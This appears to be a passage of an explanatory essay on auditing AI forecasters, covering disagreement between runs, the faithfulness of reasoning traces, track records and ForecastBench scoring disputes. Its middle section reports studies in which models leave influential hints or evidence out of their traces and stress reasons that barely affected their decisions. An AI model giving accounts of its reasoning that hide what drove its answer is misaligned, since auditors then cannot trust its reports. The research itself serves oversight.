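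The researchers took 25 predicted cruxes and 25 from the comparison of runs, and used software to group those about the same fact. The overlap is the share of groups with cruxes from both lists. A crux alone in its group can't count as shared, so even two similar lists could have a low overlap. They therefore kept the groups the same and randomly reassigned the labels "predicted" and "actual". After this shuffle, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing both labels, and a group of three has a 77% chance.

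An overlap far below the shuffled figure means the two lists mostly cover different things. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that the runs would differ on whether free throws would be decisive. One of the actual differences was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Naming cruxes at random would not necessarily have worked better, because the shuffle uses the same 50 cruxes.

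The basketball games are the cleaner test because the evidence is fixed. In the Metaculus set, each run could find different pages, and the model predicting the cruxes saw none of them, so it couldn't know, for instance, that some runs would find a measure of bankruptcy risk calculated from Frontier's accounts. It was also a different model from the one making the forecasts. For the basketball games, the same model made the forecasts and predicted the cruxes, and it had all the reports in advance, so neither missing evidence nor a change of model can explain its poor predictions.

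Even there, the nine runs didn't have identical inputs. Each run read a different combination of reports, one of the three on each team. Two runs could therefore disagree because only one of them had read a certain fact. Repeating each combination several times would separate these disagreements from those due to chance.

Part of the gap arises because the actual cruxes are more specific than the predicted ones. In the basketball set, 91% of the actual cruxes included a figure, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the shuffled overlap fell while the real overlap stayed at about 17%.

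The matching software is a bigger worry. To choose its instructions, the researchers compared its results with a language model's labels for 2,000 pairs of cruxes. The model labeled only 34 pairs as matches, and only three of those contained a predicted crux and an actual one. Three is too few to show how often the software misses such matches, which determine the overlap. The gap was in the same direction with every model they tried, but its size is uncertain. A second set of predictions for the Metaculus events changed it by about ten points.

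Reading one run worked better than asking in advance, but still missed many cruxes. For basketball, the cruxes from one run had an overlap of 18.8%, against 25.1% after shuffling, and covered only 29% of the cruxes found among the other runs. The number of distinct cruxes rose from about four with two runs to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off. For Metaculus, the cruxes from one run did about as well as the shuffled lists, and the number of distinct cruxes appeared to level off at about five.

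These disagreements don't always show in the forecasts. All nine runs picked the same winner in 30 of the 59 games, but runs can pick the same winner for incompatible reasons. One run might predict that a team will win because it will make few turnovers, while another predicts many turnovers but enough rebounding to make up for them. Someone who read only one of these runs could not tell that another run contradicted its main assumption.

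Comparing runs can't reveal a mistake that every run makes, because the runs don't disagree about it. The method also counts every crux equally, however little it matters to the forecast. Reber and colleagues mention a separate benchmark, CruxBench, that scores a model's chosen crux by how far a prediction market moves when the answer becomes known. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, not much better than the 0.007 from choosing the moment at random. Reber and colleagues identified their own cruxes from what the runs wrote, without changing any of the disputed facts to see whether the forecast moved. Some of the 28 cruxes in a typical game may therefore have had no effect on any run's forecast.

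## Whether a language model's reasoning explains its forecast

The best way to test a model's *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before its answer, is to change the evidence and run the model again, which Reber and colleagues didn't do. A trace might leave out the article that mattered most, even if it looks like a complete record of how the model got from five news articles to 70%. An outsider can check this by deleting one of the five articles, leaving everything else the same, and seeing how the forecast and the trace change.

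### What a faithful trace would do

Suppose the model puts the chance of a rate cut at 70%, and the outsider then deletes an article about inflation.

| | The model relied on the article in its trace | The model didn't use the article in its trace |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast falls to 50% | Consistent with a faithful trace | The article had an influence that the model didn't report |
| Forecast stays at 70% | The model gave a reason that may have made no difference | Consistent with a faithful trace |

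For testing, a trace is faithful if it changes to match when someone changes an input that moves the forecast. In this example, the new trace should no longer rely on low inflation and should include a reason for the lower number. A change in the trace isn't enough on its own, because a model that summarises every article in turn will write a different trace whenever an article is missing, even if that article had no effect on the forecast.

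A faithful trace should also stay much the same when only something irrelevant changes. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this on language models comparing two summaries of a document. They labelled each summary as written by a language model or by older software, sometimes falsely, and left the summaries unchanged. Both the verdicts and the explanations often shifted towards the labels.

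A forecast that stays the same after its cited evidence is deleted is harder to interpret. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, had the model deepseek-v4-flash predict outcomes of clinical trials, such as whether a trial would end early, from the plans that researchers register beforehand. After Shen deleted the passages that the model had cited as evidence, the model gave exactly the same probability for 37% of the plans. Some of those passages may not have affected the forecast. Others may have mattered but had support elsewhere in a long document, just as Ruth might have had another fact that was enough for her 90%. A small change could also be hidden by rounding if the model prefers round numbers.

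Reading a trace carefully is no substitute for these tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses a language model to grade forecasters' reasoning on five points, one of which measures coherence, that is, whether the forecast fits the reasoning. Tom's rationale would have got full marks on that point because its arithmetic fits his 70%, even though it never mentions the crowd's forecast.

### Hints in exam questions

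Much of the evidence about traces comes from multiple-choice exam questions. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the model acknowledged this in its trace.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two models six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer trace isn't necessarily more complete.

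*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported. Differences in how the hints were worded and how acknowledgements were identified may explain some of this gap. When Young applied three methods of identifying acknowledgements to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

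Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's content. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. No single percentage can therefore describe how faithful a model's traces are. A rate from exam questions also may not apply to forecasts, because a hint is a shortcut the model isn't supposed to need, whereas a forecaster is expected to use news articles as evidence and has no obvious reason to leave them out.

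### Removing an article

Sarfati and colleagues ran the test on forecasts from Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the same model they had sampled at ten temperatures. The prompt usually includes a few news articles, and the model writes a reasoning trace, an answer and its confidence that the answer is right.

The researchers removed articles one at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 pairs of prompts, one original and one missing an article. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated confidence. Removing the article moved the average by more than five percentage points in 460 pairs. In 107 of those (23%), they found no change in the trace. Across all pairs, the size of the change in confidence correlated only weakly with the size of the change in the trace (rank correlation 0.215).

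If these figures are right, someone reading this model's traces would miss nearly a quarter of the articles that changed its confidence. But the figures depend on whether the confidence really moved in all 460 pairs and the trace stayed the same in 107 of them.

#### Did the forecast move?

The model's confidence varies from run to run even when nobody changes the prompt. If one run's confidence has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of

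s × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82s

The table gives the share of pairs that would differ by more than five points if removing an article had no effect, assuming a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of one run | Pairs beyond five points by chance |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 13% |
| 6.6 points | 35% |
| 10 points | 54% |

The researchers found that 460 of 1,303 pairs (35%) differed by more than five points. A run-to-run standard deviation of 6.6 points would be enough to produce all of these differences by chance, but they don't report the actual standard deviation. Five runs of the Polymarket system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* varied by about four points. The Eternis model's confidence probably varies more, because it often changes its answer between runs, while the Polymarket system forecast a single event each time.

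Sarfati and colleagues expected the shifts to stand out from ordinary variation between runs, but they report no result for this. They could check by running each original prompt another three times and counting how often its new average differs from the original by more than five points. Some of the 460 shifts are surely real, since news articles affect this model's answers, but the five-point threshold doesn't show which ones.

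The measure can also miss large changes, because it tracks the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If the model names one court at 60% when it has an article and a different court at 60% when it doesn't, the measured shift is zero.

#### Did the trace stay the same?

The researchers compared two traces by averaging two measures of similarity. One is based on matching sequences of characters. The other is the Jaccard score, the number of distinct words that appear in both traces divided by the number that appear in either.

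Word overlap can miss a reversal in meaning. "The ruling makes a delay likely" and "The ruling makes a delay unlikely" share five of their seven distinct words, for a score of 0.71. Sentences that mean nearly the same thing can also score low. "The court will probably hear the case in London" and "A London hearing looks most likely" share only the word "London", so they score 0.08. Removing an article from the input also renumbers the later ones, so "Article 4" in one trace may become "Article 3" in another without any change in the reasoning.

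Two runs of the same prompt also produce different traces, so the researchers compared the three original traces with each other. They counted a trace as changed only if removing the article made it less similar to the originals than the originals were to each other. In the 107 pairs marked "no change", the wording therefore differed no more than it would have anyway. With so few traces per prompt, chance could easily hide a small real change.

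So the true share of unreported influence could be well above or below 23%. The weak correlation is also uncertain, because noise in both measurements would lower it even if confidence and reasoning were closely linked. In a better test, someone who doesn't know which article is missing would read both traces and say whether the argument has changed.

### Adding a false article

The researchers also added a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to each of 489 questions. A Claude Sonnet model then judged whether the forecaster had mentioned the article in its trace and whether the forecaster had accepted it.

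| What the forecaster did | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Adopted the false evidence and mentioned it | 81.2% |
| Mentioned it but resisted | 14.7% |
| Adopted it without mentioning it | 2.5% (12 questions) |
| Neither adopted nor mentioned it | about 1.6% |

The forecaster showed poor judgement in accepting almost any plausible article, but someone who read its traces would nearly always have seen where the false information came from.

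The figure of 12 questions slightly understates the problem for an outsider who has only one trace. Sarfati and colleagues ran each question three times and counted the article as mentioned if it appeared in any of the three traces. Of the 1,227 individual runs they counted as adopting the false evidence, 46 (3.7%) didn't mention the article. The comparable share of questions is 2.9%.

The results for removed and added articles are difficult to compare because one test used word overlap and the other used a judge that could recognise a paraphrase. The false articles were also written to mislead, so they probably pointed to a particular wrong answer, which would be hard to argue for without mentioning its only source. Many of the real articles may have overlapped, which would let the model cite one and take the same fact from another. Traces may therefore be most reliable when one striking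 piece of evidence decides the forecast, and less reliable when several weak pieces combine to decide it.

### Answering before any reasoning

A trace can't have produced an answer that the model had already reached before writing it. To test how often the model reaches its answer before reasoning, Sarfati and colleagues made it answer at once by inserting an empty reasoning section and the start of an answer into its reply. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times normally. They used Eternis-Forecaster 32B, which is larger than the model in the tests with articles.

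When forced to answer without reasoning, the model gave the same answer it most often reached with reasoning on 67% of the 302 test questions. The figures for two other sets of questions were 64% and 56%. The model's confidence was also similar with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. On questions where the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

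The researchers don't report how often two sets of ten normal runs would have the same most common answer, which we need to know to interpret the 67% match. Two such sets wouldn't always agree, especially on hard questions. If they agreed on 75% of questions, a 67% match would mean that reasoning hardly ever changed the answer, but if they agreed on 98%, it would mean that reasoning changed the answer on a substantial minority of questions.

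A reasoning trace can be faithful even if the model settled on its answer before writing the trace. The model processes the whole prompt, including the articles, before it writes the first word of its reasoning. If the articles name Westminster Magistrates' Court, the model may settle on that answer then and go on to write that the articles name it. The trace would correctly identify the articles as the source of the answer. This probably happens often, because the smaller Eternis model was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26 to 33% when they didn't.

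The result does suggest that some reasoning traces don't explain the forecast. If the model describes comparing three courts and gradually ruling out two, but names the same court just as confidently without reasoning, the comparison probably didn't determine its answer.

### Reading the activations

A trace may be incomplete, so an outsider with access to the model's weights can try to look inside the model. As a language model processes a text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from these numbers, without changing the model.

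Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on thousands of the forecaster's answers, each marked right or wrong, to estimate the chance that an answer was correct. The best probe was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model. Answers the model gave with 93% stated confidence were right only 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time.

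The researchers conclude that the model's activations contain a better estimate than the one it states. But the probe was trained on marked answers, which showed how often the model was wrong, so it could correct for overconfidence. The model's stated confidence had no such correction. The probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it ranked the right answer higher 75.6% of the time, against 75.8% for the stated confidence. Marked answers can also be used to correct the stated confidence directly, which the researchers did in a separate test on maths problems. For one of the two models, the corrected figures were better calibrated than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143, where lower is better).

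They then used a probe on the pairs with a removed or added article. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated confidence in 83.6% of cases, and the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.565. In the 107 pairs where they had found no change in the trace, the directions matched 78.5% of the time. They therefore describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning.

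That description is overstated. The correlation of 0.565 covers both removed and added articles, while the 0.215 for the traces covers only removed ones, so the two aren't directly comparable. The probe also reads the same runs that produced the stated confidence. If the model happened to be more confident in one run, the probe's estimate and the stated confidence would both rise, so their agreement doesn't show that removing the article had an effect. And the probe estimates only whether the answer is correct, not which article influenced the forecast or what the model left out of its trace. An outsider who has both runs can already see that the stated confidence changed.

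In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) show that a language model's explanation can be wrong even when a probe, a classifier applied to the model's activations, finds the right answer. They trained small models to write an explanation followed by a claim that software could check, and also rewarded activations from which the probe could read the right claim. In a task about computer code, the probe was right 98.6% of the time and the written claims were correct, but the explanations fluently described unrelated algorithms.

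They also ran a more direct test, *activation patching*, on an artificial task. They replaced the activations from one explanation with those from another and checked whether the model's claim changed to match. The claim changed to match in 73 to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the special training. This shows that the model was using the information, which reading the activations can't show. Sarfati and colleagues report no such test for the forecaster.

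It would be useful for an independent team to repeat all of these experiments. Some of the authors work for Eternis, which built the forecaster, and others for Goodfire, which develops tools for reading activations. Goodfire's AI agent, Silico, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the authors reviewed the results. The tests with articles used a version of the question set that isn't public. An outsider couldn't use probes on a closed model at all, because the developer doesn't release the activations.

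### Predicting the next answer

A good explanation of one forecast should help someone predict others. If Ruth said 90% because inflation was low, an outsider who knows this should be able to guess that she would give a lower probability if inflation were high. Testing explanations this way doesn't require measuring how much a text has changed.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small models answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, was given a small model's answer to one question and had to predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the small model's explanation of its first answer. The table gives the rise in the percentage of exactly correct predictions when the explanation was included.

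| What GPT-5-mini received | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most affected the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |

The researchers found the most influential sentence by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. Knowing that sentence was more useful than an explanation the model wrote afterwards, but less useful than its step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence that a reader can learn more from a model's step-by-step reasoning than from an explanation written later.

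Much of that information, however, seems to be about the passage and not the model. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a *different* model's answers, the reasoning still helped. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, improved predictions of that model's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. Reading in a trace that the passage never mentions a certain office will help predict any model's answer to a question about that office. Nisbett and Wilson similarly compared people's explanations with observers' guesses. By this kind of comparison, about six of the 24 points reflect something specific to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

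The new questions were about the same unaltered passage. A closer test for forecasts would be to change a fact, such as the inflation rate, and have the reader predict the new probability.

#### Training a model to read traces

A trace might also contain information that ordinary reading misses. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) gave copies of a model a prompt with the original model's trace and answer. They trained the copies to predict how likely the model was to give the same answer again, and how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce that likelihood. They found the right values by running every original and altered prompt ten times. For the removal task, they kept only prompts on which the model had given the same answer in at least seven of the ten runs, which makes it much less likely that they mistook noise for an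 effect.

They compared the trained copies with two much larger models that only read the trace. These are the rank correlations with the true values for the small model Qwen3.5-2B.

| | Giving the same answer again | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

Capable readers therefore miss a lot, particularly about how firm an answer is. But the trained copies didn't learn all of this from the trace. In tests on another small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the researchers trained some copies without the trace. This lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316 for predicting whether the model would repeat its answer, but only from 0.723 to 0.714 for predicting the effect of removing part of the prompt.

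The removal task is the relevant one for an auditor who wants to know which article mattered, and on that task the trace added almost nothing beyond the prompt and the answer. But the questions were logic puzzles, fact checks and maths problems, where it may be fairly obvious which parts of the prompt matter. The trace could be more or less useful for a forecast based on five articles about an uncertain event.

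### Reasons that carry little weight

Models can also stress a factor that has little effect on their decisions. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four leading models to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product, then explain the decision in a few sentences. In cases where a model had decided not to inspect the evidence, Tafveez changed one detail and asked again.

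Raising the stated probability of a problem to 70% changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decision in only 30% of cases, although 92 to 97% of its explanations mentioned the increase. In another change to the prompt, Tafveez replaced general background records with a named report that the model could search for. This gave no new information about the size or likelihood of the problem, but it changed 48 to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and only 20 to 68% of the explanations mentioned it.

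These were decisions, not forecasts, and Tafveez chose the cases because a change seemed likely to matter, so the rates don't apply to decisions in general. A model can also mention a number without claiming that it was decisive. For example, a model that writes "the risk is now 70%, but checking still costs too much" is describing a factor it considered and overruled. Even so, someone reading these explanations would overestimate how much probability mattered and underestimate how much presentation did. Similarly, a forecasting model might always discuss the base rate but actually follow the tone of the headlines.

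### When outsiders see only a summary

An outsider needs the trace to run any of these tests, but the developer of a closed model may show only a summary of it, or only the final answer with a short explanation. Young gives some idea of what the outsider could then miss. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. Both figures are rough, because a keyword search can count a passing mention as an acknowledgement, but the gap is large.

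If another model summarises the forecaster's reasoning, an outsider can't tell which model left out a missing influence. The forecaster may never have written it down, or the summariser may have cut it as unimportant. Comparing summaries made with and without an article has the same problem, because the summariser might word them differently even if the reasoning traces were the same. The outsider can still see the forecasts and measure whether removing the article changes them, even without knowing what the forecaster wrote about it.

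### The case for reading traces anyway

Some researchers think the hint experiments set the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful even if it omits the hint. A hint that the answer is C might lead a model to examine C more closely and find a good argument for it. If that argument determines the answer, a trace that gives the argument but omits the hint is incomplete but not false. Tom's rationale was incomplete in the same way. An auditor still needs to know about such an omission, but the rest of the text may be useful.

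Traces also contain information that improves forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model revises another model's forecast after reading its reasoning trace and its forecasts on related questions. The revised forecasts were 9.32% better than the originals. The improvement was 2.67% without the trace and 8.88% without the related questions, so the trace was evidently more useful. It may have helped just because it quoted relevant facts, which would be useful to the revising model even if the original model had ignored them.

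Explanations that name a specific change to the input are easier to check, because anyone can make the change and see whether the model's decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit the input so that their own decision would change. Larger models' edits worked more often, so failures may become rarer as models improve. But when the researchers had models base their edits on a rationale, the edits worked less often, even though they looked more convincing because they were smaller and closer to what people considered important.

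Young also describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can be useful for monitoring even if they don't perfectly record what happens inside the model. They can help someone watch for a particular problem as long as that problem usually leaves signs in the text. If a model writes that it relied on a report published after the forecast date, an auditor has good evidence of leakage. A trace with no such signs is much weaker evidence that no leakage occurred, as the traces of the models told to ignore events after 2022 showed.

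The case is strongest when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. Suppose a model has to forecast whether at least one of five central banks will cut its rate next month. It estimates the chances as 20%, 30%, 10%, 25% and 15% and treats the decisions as independent. The chance that none of them cuts is

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.32

so the forecast is 68%. If the model can't do this calculation in one step, it has to write down intermediate results and use them. An outsider can check by changing one. After the first two numbers, the running product is 0.56. If the outsider changes it to 0.46 and lets the model continue, the forecast should rise to about 74%. If it stays at 68%, the model wasn't using the written calculation.

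Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models in a similar way, by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes. According to Young, the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. The Eternis forecaster seems to be near the low end, since reasoning added only 1.9 points to its accuracy. Its prompts already contained the articles, and its questions mostly required it to pick out a name. A system that has to plan its own searches and combine several estimates probably depends more on its written reasoning. Its search log is further evidence for an outsider, because the system can't have used a page it never opened unless it already had the contents from another source.

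Even a calculation that the model has to write out explains only part of the forecast. The outsider can confirm that the model multiplied the five numbers to get 68%, but the trace may contain at most one sentence on why the model put the first bank's chance at 20% and not 35%. With 35%, the same calculation would have given 74%.

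## What a track record shows when the reasoning is missing

A client who can't find out why a model gave the first bank a 20% chance of cutting can still check how the model's earlier forecasts turned out. The client can do the same for a person who never wrote a rationale. Both have a track record, a dated series of forecasts and outcomes that an outsider can rescore. But the average score can hide gaps in the record, and telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes more questions than most people expect.

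### What an auditor needs

- *The exact question.* "Will the bank cut its rate by June?" might or might not include the June meeting.
- *The resolution rule.* This names the source that settles the question and says what happens if the source is late or changes its figures.
- *The time of every update.* Someone who went from 40% to 95% an hour before the announcement shouldn't get credit for 95% all month.
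- *The missing questions.* Some are questions the forecaster skipped or deleted, and others are ones the organiser cancelled. If 18 forecasts score 0.05 each and two score 0.80, deleting the two bad ones improves the average from 0.125 to 0.05.
- *Proof that the forecast came first.*

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) records much of this for a set of political forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies. It gives the date of the Metaculus figures and the later date when someone checked the questions' status, and it marks questions that changed after the forecasts. For each resolved question, it uses the date Metaculus recorded the result, not the date of the event. An auditor would want both dates, because a forecast made between them may only repeat the news.

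### Proving that the forecast came first

A forecaster can use a *hash commitment* to prove when they made a forecast without revealing it. A hash function turns any file into a short code, like the digest that identifies a model's weights. Suppose Ruth wants to commit to her 90% forecast.

1. She writes a file with the question, the resolution rule, her forecast and a long random string of characters.
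2. She runs the file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which returns a code of 64 characters.
3. She posts the code somewhere that she can't backdate, such as a newspaper notice.
4. After the bank's decision, she publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function and compare the result with the code in the newspaper.

If the codes match, Ruth had the file when the newspaper came out. Changing 90% to 10% would produce a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same SHA-256 code. The random string keeps the forecast secret in the meantime, because without it a rival who guessed the wording could try every whole percentage from 0% to 100% and see which one produced Ruth's code.

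The commitment doesn't show how many other files Ruth committed to. She could post one code for 95% and another for 5%, then open only the one that turned out well. With ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 codes cover every possible pattern of answers, so one is certain to give a perfect record. An outsider can guard against this by counting the codes she never opened, or by insisting on a single file that covers a list of questions someone else chose. Neither precaution detects codes she posted under another name.

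Cryptographic methods weaken over time, which is a further problem for forecasts about distant dates. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports a US government warning from December 2026 that AI could expose weaknesses in encryption. Encryption is a different technique from hashing, but someone with a forecast for 2060 would still be wise to commit the same file again whenever a stronger hash function comes into use.

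Tournaments avoid most of these difficulties because the organiser receives every forecast before the outcome and keeps the bad ones too. Entrants can still be selective about what they advertise. The company Preseen had two bots in the top five of a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, and a company with several entries can quote whichever did best. Reports of betting profits are also selective. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026) reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and it was reported because it was extreme. Luck alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gain, but we can't tell from it how well his forecasts would do on another set of questions.

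### Two ways to score the same forecasts

Even with a complete record, the ranking can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose Iris and Tom answer three questions that each stay open for ten days. Iris never changes her forecasts, while Tom changes his on day 9.

| Question | Outcome | Iris, days 1–10 | Tom, days 1–8 | Tom, days 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | No | 20% | 50% | 5% |
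| 3 | Yes | 70% | 40% | 90% |

On the one-term Brier scale, their average scores are:

| Scoring rule | Iris | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Last forecast only | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| Average over all ten days | 0.057 | 0.230 |

Tom scores much better than Iris on final forecasts but much worse on the daily average. A client who has to act on day 2 should prefer Iris, and one who can wait until day 10 should prefer Tom, although by then the newspapers may be just as useful. Metaculus uses both kinds of scoring. Its bot tournaments mainly use a "spot" score, which evaluates the forecast at a single moment, while its seasonal Metaculus Cup gives the most points to forecasters who are closest to the truth for longest.

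Scorers also have to decide how to score skipped questions. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, fills them in with 50%. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, so a skipped question adds nothing. In the spring tournament, FutureSearch's bot had one of the five best averages but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. It may have been one of the best bots, or it may just have been lucky on those 51.

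### Three public archives

The Good Judgment Project has put its volunteers' forecasts in a public archive at Harvard, with dates, questions, outcomes and anonymous codes for the forecasters. Outsiders can use these to recompute individual scores and check claims about skill. For example, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) repeats a claim that superforecasters became less accurate when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5%. Kokotajlo later added a note that the right figure may be 10%, and anyone with the files can check by rounding the forecasts both ways. The project's official forecasts are harder to recompute, because an outsider also needs the formula and settings the organisers used to combine the volunteers' answers and push the result closer to 0 or 100%.

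Metaculus shows each question's text, resolution rule and history of community forecasts. For its bot tournaments, it also links to code and data, including the prompt its own bots use. An outsider can therefore repeat the comparison between bots and people, and rerun Metaculus's own bots on saved inputs if the models still exist. Most other entrants' forecasts come without their code.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), publishes the most. Its forecasts, scoring code and daily estimates of each question's difficulty are all public. FRI issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous outsider's analysis, used this published material to rescore 423,396 forecasts on market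 questions.

For these questions, the main leaderboard subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's, then converts the result to an index on which higher is better:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

A is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average on all the questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.1003, so A is −0.0173. In August 2026 C was 0.0769, which gives an index of 75.6, the same as the published figure.

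In April the superforecasters' published index had been 80.3. Their forecasts dated from July 2024 and hadn't changed, and neither had A. The index fell because newer questions were harder for the market, which raised C from about 0.056. Someone who saved the two published figures without the formula might think the superforecasters had got worse. An earlier change is even easier to miss. Until 4 March 2026 the leaderboard file listed ordinary Brier scores, and since then it has listed the index under the same column names.

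### The same score from different forecasts

Suppose Iris and Tom each answer 25 yes-or-no questions. Iris gives the answer she favours 80% every time, and she is right on 20 of them. Her average score is (20 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) / 25 = 0.16. Tom knows the answers to nine questions in his special subject and gives those 100%. He has no idea about the other 16 and says 50%, so his average is also (9 × 0 + 16 × 0.25) / 25 = 0.16. A client should ask Tom about his special subject and Iris about anything else.

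The individual forecasts are enough to tell these two apart, but they can't distinguish a forecaster who researched each question from one who copied a market price if both submitted the same numbers.

### The dispute over copied prices

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems might be "aggregating market prices with extra steps", and that nobody had investigated this. It also objected to comparing new systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI. It says language models haven't matched its forecasters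 in client work, but it gives no scores and concedes that the sample is small.

The concern about copying is reasonable, and the benchmark's creators had raised it themselves. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. They called this a shortcut that reveals little about a model's abilities, and referred readers to a separate leaderboard for models that see no prices and have no tools. They also pointed out that a model could do better by looking up current prices, since those in the prompts are usually ten days old. As models learn to search for themselves, leaving the price out of the prompt may no longer prevent them from finding it.

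FRI was also cautious about its July result. It said the data fit a tie between AI systems and superforecasters better than an AI win, and that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time. It said it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. The 2024 superforecasters had also seen market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Dominus's calculations show how far copying could take an entrant.

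| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The same models answered the same questions with and without the price, so comparing the second and third rows is a counterfactual test. Most of the models' apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by giving the price as their forecast.

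Simple copying can't explain Cassi's 76.6. But a system might beat the price on one small market by averaging it with prices from larger markets on the same event, which is roughly what Good Judgment suspects. It might also have done its own research. Outside entrants don't publish their prompts, and nobody has reported running their systems without the prices. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since about half the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where any sensible forecast will be close to the price.

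Luck is another possible explanation. Dominus tested 527 entries against the price on the due date and found 442 significantly worse, after allowing for the number of tests. The article says these entries lost to the price they were shown, but that price was older and slightly easier to beat, so fewer entries would probably be significantly worse than it. No entry was significantly better than the due-date price after the same allowance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better when tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

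*Beyond Brier*, a preprint from June 2026, used ForecastBench's public data to test two ways of ranking forecasters by what they add to the market price. It concluded that neither reorders the leaderboard by what each forecaster contributed. The first method subtracts the market's score from the forecaster's. The second uses a regression to test whether a forecast helps predict the outcome once the price is known.

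### How many questions it takes

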